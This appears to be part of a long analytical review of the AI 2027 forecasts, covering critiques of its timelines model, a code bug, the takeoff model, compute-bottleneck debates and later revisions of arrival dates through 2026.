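A Reddit user, mambo-12345, reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. According to titotal, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. The new starting point is sixty billion times lower and requires 36 extra doublings, but under the formula's superexponential curve these add only eight months to the time needed to reach Lifland's 10-year threshold, which rises from 37 months to 45.

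Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), agreed that the test exposed a fault, but thought the fault had little effect on the actual forecast, which always started at 15 minutes. The acceleration is supposed to begin once AI can do useful work, so the model breaks if someone starts it long before that point.

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that the test shortens the AI's starting horizon but should also lengthen its doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, they must take longer for a less capable AI. Worked backward from 15 minutes, their formula implies that an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good answer to the test, but the forecast still depends heavily on the present doubling time. In the superexponential case, raising that time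 from 4.5 to 7 months moves the infinite horizon from 45 months away to 70, and METR's data supported either doubling time, depending on which years one used.

#### The fit to past data and the bug

titotal also ran the model backward to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. With the speedup included, the superexponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

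Much of this came from a mistake in the code. Lifland intended the *extra* speed from AI to grow exponentially from 0.1 (a multiplier of 1.1) to 7.5 (a multiplier of 8.5). At the halfway point, the extra speed would be the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code didn't subtract the 1 first, so it used the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06. As a result, the simulated AI sped up research far too early.

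Lifland's exponential case needs about 77 months of progress at the 2024 rate, including the four months for speed and cost. If half of AI progress comes from algorithms, this progress takes about 40 months in the faulty code and about 50 in the corrected code. In the write-up they amended in December, Lifland and Jurkovic put the error's effect on the model's median at about nine months.

With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matches past horizons much better and the exponential one somewhat worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit they "got lucky", because they hadn't checked the fit to the past before publishing.

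#### The public graph

The scenario's website carried a graph of time horizons rising along a superexponential curve, and Alexander and Kokotajlo posted versions of it with new AI models added. The main problem was that the curve did not come from the timelines model. titotal found that the caption said each doubling got 15% easier, though the timelines model used 10%. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look worse when included. Lifland then plotted simulation runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, saw that they looked different from the curve, and agreed that the graph was not representative.

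The error in the graph was probably the most misleading of the mistakes for ordinary readers, though fixing it changed no forecast. The curve was only a rough illustration, but someone who saw new models landing on it would naturally think they confirmed the forecast.

#### RE-Bench in the second method

titotal thought the second method was worse than the first, despite Lifland's preference for it. The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never enters the simulation. It put saturation between early 2026 and early 2027, but the forecasters typed in their own ranges: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland said that the curve had informed these judgments and agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer.

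titotal also fitted the curve without assuming where it would level off, and found that AI had almost reached its maximum score already. Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected this. Known solutions to the tasks score 1.0, so a curve that levels off near 0.5 can't be right. They have the better of that exchange, but they conceded a larger point, that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't be in the model at all. It was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizon data.

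Mowshowitz was more worried about an oddity that titotal mentioned only in passing. In the first method, Lifland and Jurkovic differ by a factor of eighty on the horizon a superhuman coder needs, but in the second they use the same median for the first gap, about half a month of work. The later gaps are supposed to cover the rest, but then the estimates for those gaps have to account for the whole disagreement, and they are mostly guesses.

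#### Many curves fit the same data

METR had only 11 data points when titotal wrote. He fitted two superexponential curves to them, each with three parameters, and both matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months in that year. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust. The fastest reached both Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds in mid-2026. METR's long-run trend reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, and a curve on which progress soon stalls reached neither.

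Lifland and Kokotajlo said they liked this part and would happily have put it on their own blog. The two sides therefore agree that in 2025 the data did not determine the date. The date depended mostly on the forecasters' beliefs about the curve and the gaps.

Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The May revision added 18 of those 27 months, and fixing the bug added the other nine. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

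### Should the "least bad" model guide decisions?

titotal offered no date of his own. What he most objected to was people making life decisions on the basis of "shoddy toy models", and he recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that the model was still the "least bad" one available, that publishing it let others find its faults, and that anyone unhappy with it should build a better one.

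In the comments on titotal's post, Ben West asked which less shoddy models he should use instead. Gregory Lewis replied that a careful person would combine many models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give AI 2027's model very little weight. Another commenter, JWS, argued that a bad formal model can be worse than none. His examples were the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*. People used that paper to justify austerity in Europe, and it became much less convincing after a spreadsheet error was corrected.

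Mowshowitz thought titotal was holding forecasters to the standards of physics, which nobody can meet when predicting what people and companies will do. People have to make decisions without waiting for a model that good. He accepted that even the least bad model has to meet some minimum standard, but he thought this one did. He still expected the superhuman coder to arrive substantially later than 2027, and would have preferred a simpler model with more uncertainty.

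Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. A person who refuses to consider AGI is implicitly assuming that it is far away, and one who avoids every major commitment is assuming that it may be close. It is better to estimate the chance of AGI arriving before graduation, perhaps 10%, and decide on that basis. This is a good argument for having a probability, but a weaker one for getting it from this model, since the student could just as well ask several forecasters who disagree with one another.

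The timelines model is weak independent evidence for 2027, because anyone who doubts the superexponential curve or the small gaps can enter other numbers and get a later date. It is more useful for locating disagreements. FutureSearch and Lifland estimated the same list of gaps, so both could see that they disagreed about feedback and codebases, and hardly at all about time horizons.

How much the dispute over the model matters depends on the probability at which someone would act. In June 2025, Lifland estimated that someone who accepted the rest of the model but was very confident that growth is not inherently superexponential would still get a chance above 10% of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Peter Wildeford, who made his own forecast from METR's data, put the chance for 2027 below 10%, with a median of 2030. A government that would start preparing at 10% could therefore mostly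 ignore the dispute. It would matter to a government that would act only above 50%, because correcting the mistakes lowered the time horizon method's estimate from 55% to 30%.

Lifland and titotal were also closer on practical advice than their tone suggests. Lifland agreed that people should generally avoid actions that would backfire badly if AGI comes late. He added that nobody can judge whether a plan is robust without at least a rough idea of how likely each possibility is, and that titotal hadn't said how likely he thought AGI was by 2030. That omission weakens titotal's advice, since there may be no plan that works equally well for every possible date.

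### What the events of 2026 tested

In a comment in January 2026, titotal wrote that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year and that AI 2027's superexponential growth had not. He was right about one version of the curve, which used Jurkovic's median inputs and the faulty speedup. That version projected that AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026, but in August 2026 the project's forecasters were still waiting even for the easier Automated Coder.

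Without the speedup, it was too early to tell whether growth was exponential or superexponential. From March 2025 to January 2026, the exponential curve gives 2.2 doublings of the time horizon and the superexponential curve gives 2.4. The resulting horizons differ by only 12%, and METR's measurements are too noisy to detect that.

AI progress on software tasks then outpaced several forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that METR's 50% time horizon doubled roughly every 3.5 months during 2025, then made a big jump at the start of 2026 that METR could not measure reliably. A METR researcher made predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and wrote the next month on the blog Planned Obsolescence that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. This is evidence against a return to the old seven-month trend, and so against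 the later dates among titotal's six curves. It also makes a date near 2027 look more plausible than it did when titotal wrote.

A horizon of 16 hours in December 2026 doesn't vindicate the superexponential formula, because steady growth leads to the same figure. A constant doubling time of 3.5 months, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, gives 16 hours in December 2026. The superexponential curve, whose doubling time starts at 4.5 months and shrinks, gives almost exactly the same result. By April 2028, however, the steady trend reaches a little over two months of work and the superexponential curve reaches ten years. At the end of 2026, the two curves differ in their current doubling time, which is about 2.4 months on the superexponential curve and 3.5 on the steady one. Measuring it would require several models released close together.

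FutureSearch's objection has had an even weaker test. The tasks that surprised Redwood Research have results that are easy and cheap to check, and FutureSearch had always expected AI to do best on those. Its largest gap was for work that can't be scored automatically, which it estimated at 18 months and Lifland at six.

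## Checking the takeoff model: how quickly superintelligence follows automated coding

In AI 2027's race ending, superintelligence arrives nine months after AI automates coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind this speed in *Takeoff Forecast*, though their median was about 13 months. They kept adjusting the forecast after settling the story's dates, which is why the two numbers differ.

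### The April 2025 ladder

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training stops growing. They divided the path from the superhuman coder to superintelligence into three steps. For each step, they estimated how long the company's human researchers would need without help from AI, and how many times faster AI would make the work at the start and end of it.

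| Step | Human-only time (80% range) | Speedup from AI | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

They also gave the first step a 15% chance of taking no time, because the first superhuman coder might already have the research taste that step requires.

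The speedup grows exponentially during each step. If humans would need T years for a step and the speedup rises from s to S, the step takes T × (1/s − 1/S) ÷ ln(S/s) years. For the second step this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10, or 0.3 years. Together, the three steps would take humans 118 years, but with the speedup they take about ten months. The median for the whole takeoff is a little longer because each step could be very slow.

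The human-only times matter less than their enormous ranges suggest, since doubling the last one to 190 years would add only two months. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* notes that these times add up to well over a century, so the forecast of a fast takeoff depends almost entirely on the speedups. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest part of a job limits how fast the whole job can go. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, it can't make research as a whole more than ten times faster.

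Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that this holds only if researchers keep running the same experiments. An AI that chooses better experiments gets more progress from each one, even if each takes as long to run as before. In a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic later agreed that the argument from Amdahl's law rested mostly on a misunderstanding of what the milestones include.

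But the evidence for the speedups is thin. To get the figure of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who thought they would work at about 60% of their usual pace with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. A staff that works thirty times faster has a thirtieth of the computing power per working hour, so it makes progress about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22). The two then multiplied this by 3 for having thirty copies of everyone and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and reduced the result to 26 because copies share blind spots.

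AI 2027 also drew an estimate of 24 from a survey of five current and former employees of AI companies. This agrees with the first estimate, but the agreement is less reassuring because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which came from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends. A third method, which multiplied the separate benefits of automated research, gave 417. The forecasters set that result aside because it felt too high.

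The 19 years for the second step also come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that it takes ten years of human research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match the best, which increases the total by half. They defined the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34. If matching the best human took ten more years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19.

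### Research taste against harder ideas

The AI Futures Project replaced this ladder in December 2025 with a model that covers both arrival dates and takeoff. It treats coding and research taste separately because coding reaches a limit sooner. Lifland told AXRP that in the model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold with today's research taste. A company that can write any program instantly still has to wait for its experiments to run. But an AI with twice the research taste learns twice as much from each experiment, so better taste can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

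This creates a loop. Better taste produces more research, accumulated research makes the software more efficient, and more efficient software produces an AI with better taste. Lifland described two numbers that decide whether the loop speeds itself up:

- **M** is how many tenfold gains in research effort the company gets, through better taste, from a tenfold gain in software efficiency.
- **β** is how many tenfold increases in accumulated research it takes to make the software ten times more efficient. It rises as ideas get harder to find.

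If M is greater than β, each doubling of AI's research uplift takes less time than the one before. The ratio between one doubling time and the last is

b = 2^(β/M − 1).

With the project's median parameters, β/M is about 1.27 and b is about 1.2. Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the previous one, and taste alone can't keep progress accelerating. The April 2025 forecast implied a ratio of about 0.7. The project attributes most of the difference to a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. That estimate is the most important number in the takeoff model, but it is a guess based on how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability in other fields. Lifland said that nobody had publicly studied this for research taste itself.

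### What the ratio does to ten doublings

If the first doubling takes one unit of time, n doublings take (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b) units. The table adds an estimate by Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the research organisation Forethought. Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that he expected each doubling of accumulated research to double AI's research ability 1.2 times, which gives a ratio of 0.89.

| Ratio of each doubling time to the last | Two doublings | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
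|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (AI 2027) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.89 (Davidson) | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 (steady growth) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.2 (December 2025 median) | 2.2 | 7.4 | 26 |

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, uplift grows a thousandfold in 13 months, and the tenth doubling takes only five days. At a ratio of 1.2, the same growth takes more than eight and a half years, and the tenth doubling takes 21 months. But the first two doublings take about seven months in the first case and nine in the second, so a company or government watching the start of a takeoff would find it hard to tell which kind it was in.

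The figure of 26 overstates how slow a real takeoff would be, since it assumes a fixed stock of chips and counts only improvements in taste. A company would keep adding computing power during the later, slower doublings, and its AI would keep getting better at coding. The AI Futures Model includes both effects, so some of its simulations reach superintelligence quickly even though taste alone would not be enough.

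The simulations also vary widely around the median. In 38% of them, taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last. In 17%, the ratio is below 0.7, so the loop is at least as aggressive as in AI 2027. By coincidence, the project also gives a 38% chance that the whole takeoff, with growing computing power included, is as fast as the April forecast's median.

Lifland thought the model made takeoff too slow. He raised its probability of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out the automation of hardware and of the wider economy. It also doesn't allow for companies switching to research that needs less computing power, which he thought they would do once they had vast amounts of AI labour. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments, but he trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates. He thought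 disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the parameter values.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten years. His medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI are about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months. The gap between the medians is larger because the long tails of late outcomes push the later date back, so it is a poor guide to takeoff length.

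In August 2026, the forecasters changed the model again to include the time a company needs to train a new AI after finding better algorithms. In the example with a ratio of 0.7, the tenth doubling takes five days, but better algorithms can't produce a better AI researcher until the company has trained one. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely and takeoff somewhat slower overall. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI gains research taste, which partly offsets the change. Halstead went further than adding training time and gave each of his simulated takeoffs a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months, to allow for delays nobody had thought of.

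### Can a fixed stock of chips support the speedup?

Many economists doubt that better researchers could do so much without more chips. If research needs both thinking and experiments, then multiplying the thinking eventually achieves little. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson sets out this objection using a standard formula for combining two inputs. If L is research labour and K is computing power, both measured relative to today and given equal weight, research output is

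(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, a fixed supply of one input limits output, however much the other grows. If K stays at 1, output can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2 the ceiling is 32, close to Davidson's figure of about 30 for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Applying a ceiling of 30 to the April 2025 ladder would lengthen the takeoff from ten months to just over four years, three of them in the last step.

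But the ceiling depends heavily on ρ. It is about 1,000 if ρ is −0.1 and 4 if ρ is −0.5. Davidson quotes researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, who made this objection but said they knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how easily chips can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by buying many more chips per researcher. The strength of this response is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if chips and researchers can replace each other and below 1 if each depends on the other.

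Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. With raw computing power as the measure, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace chips easily. The second version instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of these experiments had risen faster than wages, yet companies had spent a growing share of their budgets on them. The elasticity came out at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

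The difference determines whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as AI adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it is below 1, an explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

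The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If the true fraction was different but constant, the error wouldn't affect the results, because the method looks at changes over time. But if the fraction changed, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the findings inconclusive.

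#### Do experiments have to be large?

Much of this dispute depends on whether researchers can find good algorithms by experimenting on small models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson calls this a key crux for fast takeoffs like the one in AI 2027. If an idea shows its value only in a very large model, an AI doing research needs a lot of computing power to test it, however good it is at choosing which ideas to try.

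Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few ideas that work better at large scale may account for much of the measured progress in algorithms, which would strengthen the objection. But it also finds that some earlier studies used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of dependence on scale. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training, and suppose that capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips, even if AI researchers keep improving the algorithms.

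Daniel Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can do more research and progress could keep accelerating. This reply works well for experiments of a fixed size, but less well if experiments have to stay close to the frontier. As Whitfill and Wu point out, an algorithm that makes experiments more efficient also makes the company's largest model more efficient. The frontier then moves up by the same amount, and the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run stays the same.

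Lifland answers that better taste raises the value of each experiment, so a fixed number of experiments can still produce faster progress. He and Kokotajlo had some evidence for this in April 2025, when they surveyed eight researchers. The respondents thought that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress about six times faster than one staffed by its median researchers, even with the same computing power. AI companies also pay their top researchers very well, which would make little sense if only chips mattered. This is good evidence that taste matters among humans, but takeoff depends on how far AI can surpass the best human taste, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were extrapolating when they estimated that.

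In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) try a middle assumption, in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third. Doubling the labour then raises output by only 26%. This cuts the return on automated research by about two-thirds, leaving it too low for software progress to sustain itself. They propose testing such assumptions directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

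In the median case of the AI Futures Model, software progress does not keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which is also what the sceptics expect. The disagreement is mainly about the 38% of simulations in which taste alone is enough to sustain the acceleration, and about how much growing computing power would help in the rest.

#### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to check this as AI improves. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. They estimate that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, so for the loop to sustain itself, a 6.5-point gain would also have to multiply research effort by 2.7. That is about 15% more research effort per point.

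The gain so far has been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools gave engineers little measurable help. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from Claude. If that is right, engineers' speed rose by 9% per point, compounded. This estimate is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues think the reported speedup is probably too high and because coding is only one part of research.

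However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent acceleration. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain had come in the last four points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and cite OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had risen a hundredfold in six months. The loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but that is poor evidence that it will still be too weak in 2027.

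Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that gets better at improving algorithms from AI that gets better at most other work, where results are harder to check. Progress on algorithms could accelerate while progress on other work lags. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that much of an AI's research ability would carry over to other fields, and guessed that the jump to being superhuman at everything else would be only about half as large as the jump from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher. If they were wrong, the last step would take longer even without a shortage of chips.

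The question about chips is still open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent economic model, covers only whether AI can replace human research labour and leaves limits from training and experiments to future work.

### Does early arrival mean a fast takeoff?

In the AI Futures Model, early arrival of the superhuman coder and fast takeoff tend to go together. The ratio is at least as aggressive as AI 2027's in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where the coder arrives in 2027.

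This happens partly because some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after AI takes over coding. The forecasters also built in an assumption that if AI improves quickly at coding, it tends to improve quickly at research taste. That assumption is reasonable, but because the correlation partly comes from it, the correlation isn't separate evidence for the link.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model was right about this. He suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, for two reasons. AI companies would have vast amounts of computing power by then, so the first AI able to automate research could do a great deal of research at once. And if building such an AI took that much computing power, its methods would probably be wasteful, leaving it plenty of easy improvements to find.

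However, much of the takeoff's speed in the median case comes from growth in computing power, and Lifland expects this growth to slow a lot in the 2030s. A late takeoff could therefore begin with more chips but add them more slowly. Kokotajlo's argument is also weaker if experiments have to use models near the frontier in size, because larger models would use up much of the extra computing power.

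The link matters even if neither forecast changes. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that AI automates coding before 2030 and a 50% chance that takeoff lasts less than two years. These invented figures are consistent with all three cases below.

| How the two quantities are related | Early and fast | Early and slow | Late and fast | Late and slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival goes with fast takeoff | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
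| No relation | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Late arrival goes with fast takeoff | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

If the model is right, the government's most urgent task is to prepare for an early, fast takeoff, and if 2030 passes without automated coding, it can expect more time to respond once the takeoff starts. If Kokotajlo's suspicion is right, a delay gives the government more years to prepare but probably less time to react once the takeoff starts. A later arrival date would then be a poor reason to relax or to put off building the ability to respond quickly.

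## Finding out why the dates moved: corrected models and new evidence

Forecasters move a date because they have found a mistake in their reasoning, learned something new about the world, or both. A change is a correction if they could have made it on the day they published the old forecast, and a response to new evidence if it depended on a measurement or an AI system that didn't exist yet.

Corrected models and new evidence call for different responses from anyone with a plan. Suppose a government has decided to open talks with China once AI doubles the pace of AI research. When a forecaster fixes a mistake in a model, the correction doesn't change what AI can do, so the government only needs to check whether its own plan relied on the same mistake. But if someone measures a doubling, the government has to open the talks.

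### The five years added in December 2025

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model, and the date for the superhuman coder moved about five years later. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. The project broke the difference down roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Years added | Kind of change |
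|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 | Correction |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 | 0.6 years from new evidence |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 | Revised projection |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 | Correction |

The two years in the top row have two causes. First, the old model assumed, without the forecasters noticing, that if AI permanently doubled the output of researchers, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But researchers use up the easier ideas as they go, so the speedup from a one-time doubling of effort fades. Second, the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI helps in the years before it automates coding. About half of that reduction came from fixing the interpolation bug, and the rest from a less optimistic view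 of how the speedup builds up.

Only 0.6 of the five years clearly came from new evidence, namely that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. This evidence was mixed, because the comparison left out the 50% horizon, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. The slower growth in computing power and staff may also reflect things the forecasters learned during 2025. If all of it does, new evidence accounts for 1.6 years, still less than a third of the total.

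These figures are approximate, and in a model like this they depend on the order of the changes. Six extra doublings of the time horizon add 27 months if each takes 4.5 months, but 42 months if the forecasters have already raised the doubling time to seven months.

A reader who concluded in January 2026 that AI progress had fallen five years behind schedule was therefore mistaken. The new model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder was at most five years away. He mostly went with the model, but he still expected roughly the same events as in AI 2027, perhaps taking a year or two longer.

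He also wrote that he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends kept up their pace or if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. AI companies had recently scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and they couldn't keep doing so at the same rate once it took up most of their computing power for training. Because he wrote this down in advance, his next revision is easier to trust.

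### The faster trend of early 2026

The slowdown hadn't come by April, when Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. They wrote that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. They included measurements of three new models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6), which had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

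Part of this was also a correction, because METR had begun measuring the same AI progress more accurately. The new version of its time horizon measure had more long tasks and left out some flawed ones, and the trend through the old models came out steeper.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This judgment, prompted by new evidence, is harder to check than a doubling time. It also mattered less than the change in doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Assuming constant doubling times, that change saves 15 months for every ten doublings still to come, while lowering the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

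Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration may still not last. Kokotajlo expected a slowdown because he thought companies would run out of room to scale up the training that produces these models.

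Revenue easily passed his test. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year and kept that pace after exceeding $10 billion. Claude Code, its coding agent, alone reached $2.5 billion. Revenue is useful evidence because customers pay for work they value, which a benchmark may not measure. But revenue also grows when a company finds more customers for the same AI.

### Grading the scenario's predictions

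The forecasters also checked the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) divided the actual progress on each measurable prediction by the progress in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

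The overall figure hides wide differences:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than a leading company's did in the scenario.
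- The speedup of software research by AI was behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the *start* of 2025.

That last item is a correction, though it looks like slow progress. AI was less capable at the start than the forecasters thought, but it hadn't necessarily improved more slowly than the scenario called for.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for time horizons. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matches AI 2027's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the public graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure also depended on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, the range they preferred, while averaging all the predictions individually gave 75%, with a median of 84%.

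They converted each pace into dates by stretching the scenario's timeline from its start in April 2025. In the original scenario, the takeoff spans 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, which they moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Without that adjustment, the takeoff would run from October 2027 to early 2029 at 70% of the pace, and from March 2027 to spring 2028 at 90%.

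Scoring AI 2027's predictions for 2025 is a sensible check on its early chapters, but it barely tests the most important ones, in which AI greatly accelerates its own development in 2027. If that acceleration is weaker than predicted, the later dates will slip by more than the earlier ones did, and if it is stronger, the delay will shrink.

### Forecasting from coding uplift

By August 2026 the forecasters wanted a method that relied less on the disputed curve of time horizons. Lifland and colleagues therefore turned to coding uplift. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* the uplift that corresponds to the Automated Coder and *d* the time in which the part above 1 doubles, the wait is

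*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates of 2, 20 and 5 months give the May 2028 date. The table changes one of these estimates at a time and counts from mid-August 2026.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | February 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
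| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

These dates all fall within 20 months of one another, a much narrower spread than the time horizon method gives when people disagree about the curve, but the inputs are still partly guesswork.

Kokotajlo weighed very different estimates of the present uplift. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4. A trial of software developers by METR (2026) had found only 1.04 to 1.2, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably excluded the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It called its data very weak evidence for how much the speedup had grown. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Ryan Greenblatt, a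 researcher at Redwood Research, had also privately given him an estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labour.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the later survey coincided with Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

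Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the factor cancels and the estimated doubling time doesn't change. But the estimate would be too short if they exaggerated more as the AI improved.

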